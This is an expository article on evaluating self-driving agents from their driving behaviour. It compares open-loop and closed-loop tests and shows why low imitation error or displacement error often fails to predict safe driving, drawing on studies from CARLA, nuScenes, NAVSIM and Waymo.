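# Evaluating self-driving agents by their behaviour, whatever their design

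## Driving agents and what it means to judge them from outside

A driving agent, also called a "policy" in the research literature, is the software that drives a self-driving car. It takes in sensor data and a route, and outputs either a planned path or direct commands for steering, throttle and brake. Evaluating an agent by its behaviour means judging what the car does, on the road or in a test, regardless of how the software works. Evaluators check, for example, whether the car hits anything or stops at red lights, and how far it gets along its route. They need this method because driving agents now differ so much internally that their driving is often all they have in common.

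Driving agents vary considerably in their inputs. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), lists camera images, lidar (laser range measurements), radar, the car's own motion, detailed maps, route commands such as "turn left" and, in some recent systems, instructions in ordinary language. The output may be a steering angle, a row of waypoints for the car to follow, or a distribution over possible paths. When the output is a path, a separate controller has to convert it into steering and pedal commands, so the behaviour an observer sees depends partly on the controller.

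### Modular and end-to-end agents

Engineers have traditionally built driving software as a chain of modules. Perception finds the objects around the car, prediction estimates where they will go, planning chooses a path, and control carries it out. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) uses a compact agent of this type in CARLA, a simulator of urban driving. At every timestep, a detector turns the lidar scan into boxes around the other road users. A tracker matches these boxes with earlier ones and estimates each object's speed from the distance its box has moved. The planner takes the tracked boxes and the navigation goal and produces waypoints, which a controller converts into steering and throttle. Engineers can inspect the data passed between any two modules.

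An end-to-end agent replaces the chain with one learned system. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) defines it as a system in which a neural network makes the main driving decisions, whatever its inputs and outputs. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained a simple one that takes a camera image, the car's current speed and one of four route commands, and outputs only a steering angle. It doesn't produce an intermediate list of vehicles or a forecast of their movements that could be inspected.

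Most current agents lie somewhere between these two. Guan and colleagues point out that many end-to-end systems keep considerable internal structure. UniAD, an influential example from 2023, still detects, tracks and forecasts, but its designers organised these tasks around the final plan. Other agents mix learned and hand-written parts. The agent in *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), built from the open-source driver-assistance model openpilot, uses a network to choose the path and a layer of rules to set the speed. The paper also lists UniAD as the "modular" member of the end-to-end family, so the two labels can overlap.

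### Why tests of the parts cannot compare the wholes

Each module in a chain has its own natural test. To test a detector, an evaluator runs it on recorded scans in which the position of every vehicle is known, then counts how many vehicles it detects and how many it reports that are not there. The standard summary is average precision. Codevilla and colleagues call this evaluation by decomposition. They consider it extremely fruitful but note that it applies only to modular systems. Their own steering network reports no objects, so it has no detection accuracy to measure. UniAD does report objects, which could be scored, but the scores would not show how much the plan depends on those objects. Guan and colleagues warn that a jointly trained network may rely on the car's own motion or the route signal and make little use of the images.

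Testing parts separately can still be useful. Schreier and colleagues put 16 detection models, one after another, into the same agent and had each version drive 36 routes of about 1.5 km. Average precision correlated at about 0.8 with Driving Score, a CARLA measure that combines route completion with infractions, and at 0.9 with the number of collisions. A detection score designed for driving did slightly better on both. The detection metrics took around four minutes to compute, while driving the routes with a single model took three days, so the metrics are a practical way for an engineer to choose a detector. But only the detector varied, and Schreier and colleagues caution that a different planner might depend on different cues. This limits what the results can show about agents of different design, which differ in the parts that the study held constant.

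Every agent moves a car, whatever its design. In *A review of CAV safety benchmarking*, a study for the British Standards Institution of how to assess connected and automated vehicles (CAVs), Reed (2021) therefore looked at the behaviour of the complete vehicle, "agnostic to the sensors and algorithms used". Gao and colleagues took this approach with seven agents, including a vision-language model, a planner built on a learned model of how the scene will evolve, and UniAD. They ran each agent through the same 433 simulated scenes reconstructed from real drives. A run scored zero if the car caused a collision, left the road or strayed 4 metres or more sideways from its route. Otherwise the score rose with progress, reaching its maximum of 1 at 80% of the recorded drive's progress. UniAD averaged 0.12 and Lao Siji 0.91, and neither score required looking inside a network. The ranking needs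 some care because the two highest-scoring agents had trained on other scenes from the same source, and Gao and colleagues used the 433 scenes to choose between versions of their own agent.

When an agent is judged only from outside, a collision shows that it failed but often not why. Reed therefore proposes that automated vehicles continuously record what they have detected, decided and done, an idea borrowed from "commentary driving", in which police drivers describe aloud what they notice and intend. If the records of a minor crash pointed to poor perception in low light, a regulator could ban night driving and leave the daytime service running. Such records complement an outside view but can't replace it because, as Reed notes, a car that fails to detect a red light will not log that it ran one.

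### How agents learn to drive

The commonest way to train a driving agent is imitation learning, in which the agent learns to reproduce what a recorded expert driver did. The training data of Codevilla and colleagues consist of many recorded moments, each with an observation $o_i$ (the camera image), a route command $c_i$ and the expert's action $a_i$ (the steering angle). The network $F$ has a large set of adjustable parameters $\theta$. Training searches for the parameters that minimise the mean squared error between predicted and recorded actions over all $N$ moments:

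$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\lVert F(o_i, c_i, \theta) - a_i\right\rVert^2$$

If the expert's steering value was 0.3 and the network returns 0.1, that moment adds 0.04 to the sum, and an error twice as large adds four times as much. The formula has no term for kerbs, pedestrians or collisions, which affect it only indirectly, because the expert avoided them. The expert can be a human or a program, and here it was an automated driver that received the exact position of everyone on the road from the simulator. For agents that output a path, the corresponding quantity is displacement error, the distance between the planned path and the path the recorded driver took.

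Reinforcement learning dispenses with the expert's answer and uses a numerical reward instead. The agent drives, nearly always in simulation, and a reward function $R$ assigns a number to each step on the basis of the state $s_t$ of the scene, the action $a_t$ and the state that follows. In the notation of Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, the total for a drive $\tau$ is

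$$G(\tau) = \sum_{t} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

and training adjusts the agent to raise the expected value of $G$. Everything then depends on what the designer puts into $R$. Earlier work often added up many terms, for position, orientation, speed and so on. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, built theirs mainly on one, the share of the route completed, and trained on 300 million samples of simulated driving in CARLA.

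### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

Suppose a parked van blocks the lane on a two-way street. In the recording, a human driver slows down, lets an oncoming car pass, pulls out around the van and returns to the lane.

In an open-loop test, the agent receives this recording frame by frame. At each frame it produces a plan, and the evaluator measures how far the plan lies from the human's path. The next recorded frame then follows, whatever the agent planned. If the agent steers a little too weakly, each plan might pass 30 cm closer to the van than the human did. The next frame still comes from where the human put the car, so the deviations don't accumulate, and the test shows a small, steady error. An agent that would have waited behind the van for two seconds longer may receive a larger error, although nothing is wrong with waiting. Guan and colleagues point out that a logged path is one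 driver's response to one situation, and not necessarily the best one.

In a closed-loop test, the simulator (or a real car) carries out the agent's commands, and the agent's next input depends on the result. If the agent steers too little, the van is closer in the next image, and the agent must correct its steering or brake to avoid hitting it. Real driving works this way too. As *Comfortably Stuck* (2026), a critique of one closed-loop benchmark, observes, every scene a driver meets follows from earlier actions, including mistakes. For safety reasons, most closed-loop testing takes place in simulation. In a non-reactive simulation, only the ego vehicle (the car that the agent controls) moves freely, while all other traffic repeats its recorded movements. If the agent pulls out around the van too early, the oncoming car will not brake. The AlpaSim scenes that Gao and colleagues used are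 non-reactive. In a reactive simulation, a driver model controls the oncoming car so that it can respond, but that model may not be realistic.

Open-loop and closed-loop tests can disagree about which agent is better. Codevilla and colleagues found only a weak correlation between steering error and successful driving, and *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) finds no significant correlation between displacement error and Driving Score among newer agents. But in the comparison of five agents in *DriveE2E* (2025), the one with the largest displacement error also drove worst.

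### What training optimises, what tests measure, what people want

It is easy to confuse the quantity developers train an agent on, the quantity evaluators judge it by, and the quality of driving people care about. Codevilla and colleagues trained their network to minimise squared steering error and judged it chiefly by the share of trips it completed in the simulator. They wanted a car that drives safely, comfortably and within the rules.

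No formula exists for that last quantity. Knox and colleagues list progress, travel time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, passengers' experience and effects on everyone outside the car. They add that passengers, cyclists, residents and regulators would weight these differently, and that the weights would also vary by region. They found no research on how to measure whether a given formula matches the interests of the people affected. Attempts to describe good driving in words have been a little more successful. Reed reproduces nine principles from CertiCAV, a British project on safety criteria, which include keeping reasonable safety margins, behaving considerately and not obstructing traffic without good reason. Human drivers can apply a word like "considerately", but programmers would struggle to turn it into code.

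The quantity an agent is trained to maximise can differ greatly from what its designers intended. Knox and colleagues examined reward functions from research papers published between 2017 and 2020, and compared how each would score two drives. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it never leaves its parking space. Of the nine functions that allowed the calculation (one of them written for a racing game), seven gave the crash the higher total. These are old research prototypes, so the result is not evidence about the rewards in use today, but it does show why an evaluator should distinguish the training reward from the intended behaviour. If an agent trained on such a reward crashes often, the crash count alone doesn't show whether training failed to raise the reward or succeeded.

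An agent can also score well on a test without driving well. On HUGSIM, another closed-loop benchmark that Gao and colleagues used, the unmodified openpilot model had the best no-collision score of the seven agents. It often stalled, which helped it avoid collisions but meant that it completed only 22% of its routes on average, the lowest figure in the comparison. Gao and colleagues recognised the problem and left openpilot out of the ranking, but a reader who saw only the collision scores would have picked it as the safest agent.

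Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Staying near the centre of the lane, for example, goes along with good driving until agents are trained to do it. If it earns enough reward, an agent behind the parked van can collect more by sitting there than by pulling out. Knox and colleagues found a published reward that penalised lane changes, and they note that it would discourage moving over to give room to a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. They distinguish hints about how to drive, such as lane position, from outcomes that people want for their own sake, such as the absence of collisions. They argue that optimising a correctly weighted combination of wanted outcomes can sacrifice one for another but does not make the driving worse overall. The argument seems right, but it assumes the correct weights, which nobody has.

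An evaluator who judges agents from outside makes a series of decisions, and the early ones constrain the later ones. The first is which sensors, route information and controller each agent gets, since an agent with better directions can score higher without driving better. The evaluator then chooses which outcomes to measure and how to combine them. Driving Score and the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS) of the NAVSIM benchmark are two existing ways to do this. Next, the evaluator picks the environment, from plain recordings to fully interactive simulation, and the situations the agent must face in it, some of which should be absent from its training. The evaluator can also check the agent on held-out metrics, which must play no part in training or selecting it, so someone has to set them aside before training begins. The evaluator can then compare the scores with how people judge the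 same driving, and finally with the record of crashes on public roads, which takes the longest to accumulate.

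## Why low training error does not show good driving

An agent trained by imitation can match the recorded driver closely on new recordings and still drive badly. Training already measures the agent's error against the recorded driver. This error takes little computation, requires no simulator and puts nobody at risk, so researchers have often used it, or the closely related displacement error, to compare agents. They normally compute it on recordings kept out of training, so that an agent can't do well by memorising its examples.

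### Steering error and completed trips

In the founding experiment on this question, published in 2018, Codevilla and colleagues trained 45 versions of their steering network. The versions differed in the amount of training data (0.2 to 80 hours), the camera views, the depth of the network, the loss function and the techniques used to discourage memorising. They tested each version at 11 stages of training, both on recordings, where they compared its steering with the expert's, and in CARLA, where it drove 25 trips in a town and weather absent from its training. Its success rate was the share of trips it completed. The expert program supplied throttle and brake, so the trips tested only the network's steering.

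With the usual set-up of one forward-facing camera and undisturbed expert driving, the correlation between squared steering error and success rate was −0.39. Larger errors tended to go with fewer completed trips, but a straight-line fit accounted for only about 15% of the variation. Other recordings and other error measures correlated more strongly with success rate.

| Error measure | Recordings | Size of correlation with success rate |
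|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Front camera | 0.39 |
| Squared error | Front camera, steering disturbed | 0.54 |
| Squared error | Three cameras | 0.77 |
| Absolute error | Front camera | 0.61 |
| Thresholded relative error | Front camera | 0.64 |
| Left/straight/right disagreement | Front camera | 0.65 |

In the disturbed recordings, the expert had to recover from random jolts to the steering. The two extra cameras faced 30 degrees to the left and right. Thresholded relative error is the share of moments at which the network's steering $\hat a$ differs from the expert's $a$ by at least a set fraction $\alpha$ of the expert's value, $|\hat a - a| \ge \alpha|a|$. A small steering error therefore counts on a straight road but not in a sharp turn. The three-camera figure of 0.77 is high for this experiment, because success rate correlated equally well with the distance driven between infractions,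 itself a measure of driving.

For each error measure, Codevilla and colleagues calculated the correlation using only the better half of the networks, as ranked by that measure. This suits a developer choosing among decent candidates. But cutting off one end of a range usually lowers a correlation, so steering error probably separates good networks from bad ones better than 0.39 suggests. The rows of the table may also describe different networks, since the ranking was done separately for each measure. And with 25 trips per evaluation, a single trip changes the success rate by 4 percentage points. This noise would lower the measured correlation even if the underlying relationship were perfect.

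A second analysis came closer to what developers do. Codevilla and colleagues took small groups of networks that differed in one respect, such as depth or amount of data, and checked whether the network with the lowest error was also the best driver. The network with the lowest squared error was the best driver in 6 of 12 comparisons. The groups had only two to four members and some networks tied, so picking at random would have been right almost five times. The network with the lowest thresholded relative error was the best driver in 10 of the comparisons.

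They also compared two networks with similar prediction error. One had trained on squared error with only the front camera, the other on absolute error with three cameras. Their steering looked much alike when plotted over time, and both often departed from the expert's. Yet in the town used for training, the first network crashed in every trial, typically because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction, while the second completed most of its trips. One sign of this difference was visible in the plots. The first network made a brief but large error in a turn, which had almost no effect on its average error.

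### How small errors turn into bad driving

A recording contains only the situations that the expert got into. An expert who keeps to the middle of the lane provides no examples of a car with two wheels on the verge. If a network drifts there, it has to steer from images unlike those it trained on, and it may well make a larger error that takes it further off. Guan and colleagues describe how such errors compound until the car leaves its route or hits something. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to refine agents after imitation, adds that training data contain few examples of recovery. The correlations in the table fit this explanation, since they rose when the recordings included disturbed driving or sideways views, which test whether a network can recover. A training method called DAgger addresses this problem by letting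 the agent drive, having a teacher supply the right action for each situation it reaches, and training the agent again on those situations.

Distance from the expert's path also doesn't distinguish a harmless deviation from a dangerous one. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) gives the example of a car on a motorway that could move into the left or right lane. Both moves may be equally far from the recorded path, but if another car is in one lane, only the move into the other lane is safe. Yang and colleagues point out that two paths can also differ in comfort despite having similar displacement errors, as when one is smooth and the other involves needless hard braking.

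When several paths are equally good, training on squared error can produce a network that plans a bad path instead. Suppose a box lies in the middle of a wide road, and half of all drivers pass it 1.5 metres to the left, half 1.5 metres to the right. A network that always plans to pass on the left is exactly right half the time and 3 metres off the other half, so its mean squared error is $(0 + 9)/2 = 4.5$. A network that plans to drive straight into the box is always 1.5 metres off, so its mean squared error is only $1.5^2 = 2.25$, and training would lead to this second network. With absolute error, both networks average 1.5 metres, so training would no longer favour hitting the box, but it wouldn't favour avoiding it either. Designers can avoid this problem by having the network output several possible paths with a probability for each.

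Most driving is uneventful, so a few decisive moments have little effect on the average error. Ten minutes of driving at ten frames per second produce 6,000 frames. If a network steers perfectly except for one second in a turn, when it is off by 0.5, its mean squared error is $10 \times 0.25 / 6000$, or about 0.0004, even though that mistake could cause a crash. For comparison, two of Codevilla's networks, one trained on squared error and one on absolute error, had squared errors of 0.0010 and 0.0012 in the familiar town. The network with the larger error completed 24 of its 25 trips, while the other completed 21.

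Real recordings also show that averaging over mostly easy frames can hide much of the difference between agents. Codevilla and colleagues compared three published networks on predicting whether the driver would accelerate, brake, turn left or turn right in 1,816 dashboard-camera videos. Over all frames, the weakest network was right 78.0% of the time and the strongest 83.3%. On straight stretches they were almost level, at 90.0% and 90.4%, but in turns they scored 32.4% and 50.7%. The networks did not drive, so the comparison can't show which would have crashed less.

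Finally, an average error doesn't show whether errors cancel out. Suppose two agents each end every step 2 cm to the side of where the recorded driver would have gone, at ten steps per second. Agent A always errs to the right, while agent B errs to the right or left at random. Both have a mean squared error of 4 cm². After $n$ steps, A is $2n$ cm off course, but B is typically about $2\sqrt{n}$ cm off, because most of its errors cancel. After ten seconds, A is 2 metres off course and B is typically about 20 cm off. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 85 cm to spare on each side, so A crosses the line after 4.3 seconds.

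Codevilla and colleagues had the same intuition and designed an error measure for it. It adds up the signed steering errors over $T$ further steps, weighted by speed $v$, before taking the absolute value:

$$\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{i\in V}\left|\sum_{t=0}^{T}(a_{i+t}-\hat a_{i+t})\,v_{i+t}\right|$$

Here $V$ is the set of recorded moments. Errors in opposite directions cancel in the inner sum, so agent B scores far better than agent A. Yet this measure predicted success no better than plain absolute error, which surprised its designers. My example may exaggerate the problem because it assumes that neither agent notices its drift. An agent that can see the lane markings may correct itself. A steady bias is still worse than noise of the same size, but there is only weak evidence that it accounts for much of the gap in practice.

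### Planning without looking at the road

In 2023, two studies showed how well an agent could score on displacement error without seeing its surroundings. Both used nuScenes, a dataset of about 1,000 short scenes recorded mainly in Boston and Singapore. Researchers commonly used it to compare end-to-end agents by the distance between planned and recorded paths over the next three seconds.

Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, trained a small network without camera or lidar input. It received only 21 numbers: the car's recent positions and headings, its speed, acceleration and turning rates, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. Its average displacement error was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 for VAD, a full camera-based system that also received the car's motion, and a published figure of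 1.03 for UniAD. The command helped the network somewhat because, by common practice, it came from the recording. If the human driver moved more than 2 metres to the left within the next three seconds, the command was "left". Without the command, the network's error was 0.35 metres.

VAD had fewer predicted collisions, 0.14% against 0.19%, but the difference was two or three cases out of 4,819. The collision check was also too coarse to measure such a small difference reliably. It divided the road into half-metre squares and registered collisions on about 2% of the human driver's own paths, although the human had hit nothing. Zhai and colleagues never proposed their network as a driver and called it an "impractical toy".

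One objection was that the network received the car's past path, which a human driver had produced. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) removed the past path and kept only the car's current motion and the command. They also used a finer collision grid and introduced a measure of the share of planned paths that run into a kerb or other road boundary.

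| Agent | Displacement error (m) | Collides with road users (%) | Crosses road boundary (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps going straight at current speed | 0.83 | 1.08 | 8.62 |
| Network with own motion only | 0.35 | 0.37 | 2.93 |
| VAD, own motion given to planner | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 |
| UniAD, own motion given to planner | 0.46 | 0.37 | 1.59 |
| VAD, without own motion | 1.25 | 1.09 | 3.82 |
| UniAD, without own motion | 1.03 | 0.77 | 1.93 |

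The blind network still had the lowest displacement error in this comparison, but the order is different in the boundary column. UniAD without motion data had nearly three times the blind network's displacement error and a higher collision rate, though its plans left the road less often. Continuing straight at the current speed gave a lower displacement error than both camera-only versions, which is less surprising given that 73.9% of nuScenes is driving straight ahead.

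Li and colleagues then tested how much VAD used its cameras. When they replaced every image with a blank one, its object detection failed completely, but its displacement error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. When they halved the speed reading and left the images unchanged, the error rose to 3.19 metres. The blank images harmed safety more than the small rise in displacement error would suggest, with the collision rate rising from 0.33% to 0.54% and the rate of boundary crossings from 2.47% to 3.71%.

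Displacement error can also rise when an agent gets better at something important. Li and colleagues added a map-reading task to their own simple camera-based planner. Its displacement error rose from 0.55 to 0.96 metres, but boundary crossings fell from 4.26% to 2.60%, and the collision rate in turns fell from 2.25% to 0.78%. Collisions increased on straight roads, and because turns made up only about 13% of the evaluation scenes, the overall collision rate rose slightly. An agent can also have a low rate of boundary crossings because it barely moves. When the researchers gave VAD input indicating that the car was standing still, it planned hardly any movement and seldom crossed a boundary.

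These results cover only plans made on recordings, since nobody drove a car with these agents. *DriveE2E* later tested Zhai's network in closed-loop simulation, where it completed 1% of its test drives and had a Driving Score of 29. It also ranked last of five agents on displacement error in that benchmark's more varied traffic. The failure on nuScenes was therefore partly due to the dataset, and displacement error on harder recordings can expose an agent that merely continues its current motion. Five agents are too few to show that displacement error ranks capable drivers correctly.

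### Giving more weight to difficult moments

If easy frames dominate the average, one remedy is to give difficult frames more weight. Aich and colleagues tried this after repeating Codevilla's comparison under harder conditions. They used 36 CARLA routes averaging about 1.5 km, agents that also controlled speed, and Driving Score as the main measure of driving. The correlation for thresholded relative error was 0.56, slightly lower than the 0.64 in the earlier study, but the correlation for left/straight/right disagreement fell from 0.65 to 0.22.

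Their new measure uses the network's uncertainty to find the difficult frames. They run the network several times on the same frame, each time with a different random part of it switched off, and compute the variance $u_i$ of the outputs. If the plans hardly differ, the network has probably seen many similar situations. If they scatter, the situation may be rare or confusing. The measure multiplies the error on each frame by a power of this variance and adds up several kinds of error $\mathcal{L}_t$, such as squared and absolute error:

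$$\text{UWE} = \sum_{t}\beta_t\,\mathbb{E}_i\!\left[u_i^{\gamma}\,\mathcal{L}_t(a_i,\hat a_i)\right]$$

The exponent $\gamma$ determines how strongly uncertainty counts, and the weights $\beta_t$ determine how much each kind of error contributes. If $\gamma = 1$ and an agent makes the same error on two frames, but its outputs vary ten times as much on the second, the second frame contributes ten times as much to the total.

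This measure had a correlation of 0.69 with Driving Score, compared with about 0.61 for the best earlier measure. The paper reports this difference of 0.08 as a relative improvement of "over 13%". When Aich and colleagues estimated uncertainty from several separate networks, the correlation rose to 0.80.

These figures need some caution. Aich and colleagues optimised the weights $\beta_t$ and don't describe testing them on agents that weren't used in the optimisation. All 82 agents were variants of TransFuser, a system that combines camera and lidar. Some were the same network with 10% to 30% of its units switched off during driving to widen the range of quality. Tests outside simulation used small remote-controlled vehicles. On short indoor courses with traffic lights and moving toys, uncertainty weighting had the highest correlation with every driving measure. On longer outdoor routes,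 it was best at predicting success, but plain absolute error was better at predicting Driving Score.

Switching off parts of a network also requires access to its inside, which an evaluator comparing different designs may not have. In the same study, Aich and colleagues took the uncertainty values from a single network and applied them to all the agents. The correlation stayed at 0.67 or 0.73, depending on how long that network had trained. Much of the benefit may therefore come from knowing which frames are hard, whichever agent is under test. If so, an evaluator could weight the recordings once and use the same weights for every agent, without needing access to the inside of each one. Nobody has shown that this works beyond variants of TransFuser.

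### When lower loss does go with better driving

The most favourable evidence comes from Waymo, the robotaxi company. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 models of one design, with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, on about 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. The models receive a processed description of the scene, including the positions of road users, the road layout and traffic lights. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every movement in a fixed list, for the Waymo car and for others around it. The training loss is cross-entropy, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the movement that actually followed. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. Such a model can assign high probability to both ways around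 the box in the road and low probability to the middle.

As the computing power $C$ used for training increased, the loss of the best model for each budget fell roughly as

$$L(C) = aC^{b} + L_\infty$$

where $b$ is negative and $L_\infty$ is a floor that more computing would not remove. Displacement error improved in a similar way.

For the closed-loop test, Baniodeh and colleagues briefly retrained the models to plan for the Waymo car along a given route. Each simulated drive lasted 30 seconds. Some of the traffic replayed its recorded movements, and some could react. Ten times a second, the model generated 128 possible paths, a fixed rule picked one, and the simulator carried out the first tenth of a second of that path. The rule favoured paths close to the others but also gave some weight to progress, which the researchers adjusted until all models were about equally assertive. A drive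 counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or if its progress along the route differed greatly from the human driver's. The number of failures fell as training compute rose, following a curve of the same form as the loss.

This is good evidence that lower loss went with better closed-loop results in this series of models. It is weaker evidence about safety, because two of the three kinds of failure are departures from the human's progress, which is close to what the models were trained to imitate. We can't tell from a fall in total failures how far collisions fell. Baniodeh and colleagues also say their range of compute is too narrow to establish a power law for closed-loop results.

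The evidence suggests that training loss predicts how well a model drives when developers make the same model larger and train it on more data, but may not when they change what or how it learns. The Waymo study changed only scale and found that loss predicted driving. Codevilla's 45 networks were also variants of one design, but they differed in their loss functions, camera views and regularisation, and squared error was a poor guide to their driving. The Waymo study had no second design, so it could not test whether loss predicts driving across designs. It does suggest that earlier studies found a mismatch because they compared models that differed in architecture, size and training objective all at once. That is plausible, and *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* found no significant correlation among newer agents of different design.

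Training losses also often cannot be compared directly across designs. One agent's loss may be in squared steering units, another's in metres and a third's in log probability, and an agent trained purely by reinforcement learning has no imitation loss. Displacement error provides a common scale for agents that output a path, but it still penalises sensible departures from the recording.

### What training error is still good for

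Within a single project, error on recordings is useful for deciding whether more data will help. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses it to estimate how much more driving a team must record for a given improvement. With 16 to 8,192 hours of training data, three measures based on distance from the recorded path improved at similar rates, with an exponent of about −0.4, so doubling the data removes about a quarter of the error that more data can remove. The estimates were slightly optimistic, and each further improvement required far more data than the one before. The study also compares progress in lane keeping, lane changes and turns, which can help a team decide what to record next.

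Closed-loop results can improve with data too. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that collisions and road departures became rarer on unseen scenes as the training set grew, for both imitation and reinforcement learning. For the imitation model, the gains levelled off after roughly 20,000 scenes. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) found a power law for displacement error. It also ran closed-loop tests, but on reconstructed scenes that didn't match the open-loop ones, so the two trends are not directly comparable.

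Unlike simulations, recordings contain real images and real traffic. Li and colleagues give this as one reason open-loop tests are popular, along with the difficulty of simulating other drivers convincingly. If error jumps unexpectedly after a software change, developers have good reason to look for a fault before spending days on simulated driving. An open-loop test is more informative if the evaluator reports turns, merges and other demanding situations separately and includes recordings of recovery from mistakes. A developer who wants to use it to choose between versions can first run a sample of them in closed loop and check that, for the kind of change being considered, versions with lower error drive better.

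## Giving agents of different design the same test

Two agents driving through the same scenes take different tests if one has a detailed map and the other must find the lanes in camera images. A better controller can also give one of them an advantage. An evaluator comparing designs therefore has to give every agent the same sensors, map and controller, or the scores will partly measure the equipment. If the evaluator is choosing between finished cars, each developer can pick their own equipment, because it comes with the car.

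### What an agent receives and what it returns

A test's interface consists of the inputs it gives an agent and the outputs the agent must return. NAVSIM, which scores plans on short scenes from real recordings, has a simple interface. According to NAVSIM's *Understanding and creating agents*, the developer writes a function called `get_sensor_config()`, which lists the sensors the agent needs, and another called `compute_trajectory()`, which plans the car's path. The planning function receives the sensor data, the car's own position, speed and acceleration, and a command to go left, straight or right. It must return a series of future positions, each with a forward distance, a sideways distance and a heading. For a car going straight ahead at a constant 10 metres per second, with one position every half second, the output would begin (5, 0, 0), (10, 0, 0) and end after four seconds at (40,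 0, 0).

The CARLA Leaderboard is a public competition in the CARLA simulator. According to CARLA's *Get started with Leaderboard 2.1*, it calls the agent's `run_step()` function at every time step, and the function must return a control command for the car.

| | NAVSIM | CARLA Leaderboard 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Up to 8 cameras and a merged lidar scan | Up to 8 cameras, 2 lidars, 4 radars, satellite positioning, motion sensor, speedometer |
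| Route | Left, straight or right | List of points, each with a command |
| Detailed map | Not available | Only in the MAP track |
| Output | Path for the next 4 seconds | Direct controls |
| Controller | Same for all agents | Supplied with the agent |
| Planning | Once per scene | Every time step |

CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* also forbids privileged information, meaning data that the simulator has but a real car would not, such as the exact positions of other vehicles. Teams that use it risk a ban.

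More sensors do not always produce a higher score. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024), in *NAVSIM*, trained several versions of TransFuser with different inputs. Its PDMS was 84.0 with the usual three camera images, 80.3 with a single narrow front camera, and 84.1 with five cameras. A version without lidar scored 83.8, about the same as UniAD with eight full-size cameras. Dauner and colleagues suspect that the scoring rules are part of the reason, because the rules ignore certain collisions from behind, which makes a rear view less useful. A rear view can be essential in a different test. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, describe an agent that fails to give way to emergency vehicles approaching from behind because it has no rear camera and can't tell them from ordinary traffic by lidar.

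Route commands need a similar check. NAVSIM takes them from the map, not from the human driver's future path as on nuScenes. *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, by Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, explains that the software finds the point 20 metres ahead along the route and gives the command "left" or "right" if that point lies more than 2 metres to one side. The command therefore doesn't reveal whether the human braked or swerved.

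Privileged information can also affect a comparison through training, where it is usually allowed. Many CARLA agents learn from an automated expert that can detect pedestrians behind parked vehicles. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) restricted such an expert to what its student's sensors could plausibly detect and made it drive more cautiously. With the same network and amount of data, the student's Driving Score on 36 long routes rose from 22.5 to 34.1, although the expert drove no better than before. A gap in score between two agents that learned from different experts is therefore weak evidence about their designs.

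### Controllers, planning rate and computing time

The software between a network's output and the pedals can change an agent's score considerably. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) describes an agent called TransFuser++ that outputs a path and a probability for each of four speeds: 0, 7, 18 and 29 km/h. If it assigns 60% to 29 km/h and 40% to stopping, a controller that takes the most likely speed drives at 29 km/h, while one that takes the weighted average drives at about 17 km/h. In the paper's tests, averaging raised the Driving Score from 40 to 50 and reduced collisions with vehicles from 1.25 to 0.83 per kilometre.

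A hand-written rule raised the Driving Score another 10 points, from 60 to 70. CARLA paints stop signs on the road, and the bonnet hid them from the camera once the car was on top of them. The agent often slowed down, lost sight of the sign and drove on, so Jaeger and colleagues changed the controller to remember the sign and hold the brake. Someone comparing only the final scores might credit the network with this improvement.

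Software that adjusts a plan can also make it worse. UniAD normally moves its planned path away from areas it predicts will be occupied. In NAVSIM, this step lowered its score from 83.4 to 75.2, mostly because it made less progress and drove off the road more often, so Dauner and colleagues switched the step off for their main comparison. An evaluator should therefore state which adjustment steps belong to the agent and which belong to the test.

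Even a shared controller may suit some agents better than others. A controller that steers towards a nearby point on the path can take tight bends at low speed but may be unstable at high speed. Zimmerlin and colleagues made the distance to this point depend on speed, so that the controller aims about 3 metres ahead at 30 km/h and 7 metres ahead at 70 km/h. A controller tuned for low speeds will put a faster agent at a disadvantage.

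How often an agent replans also affects its score. In closed-loop tests on nuPlan, the simulator and dataset from which NAVSIM takes its scenes, learned planners scored highest when they replanned twice a second instead of ten times. Dauner and colleagues expected a lower rate to limit the build-up of errors and make the controller more stable. NAVSIM goes further and keeps one plan for the full four seconds, which disadvantages designs that depend on frequent corrections.

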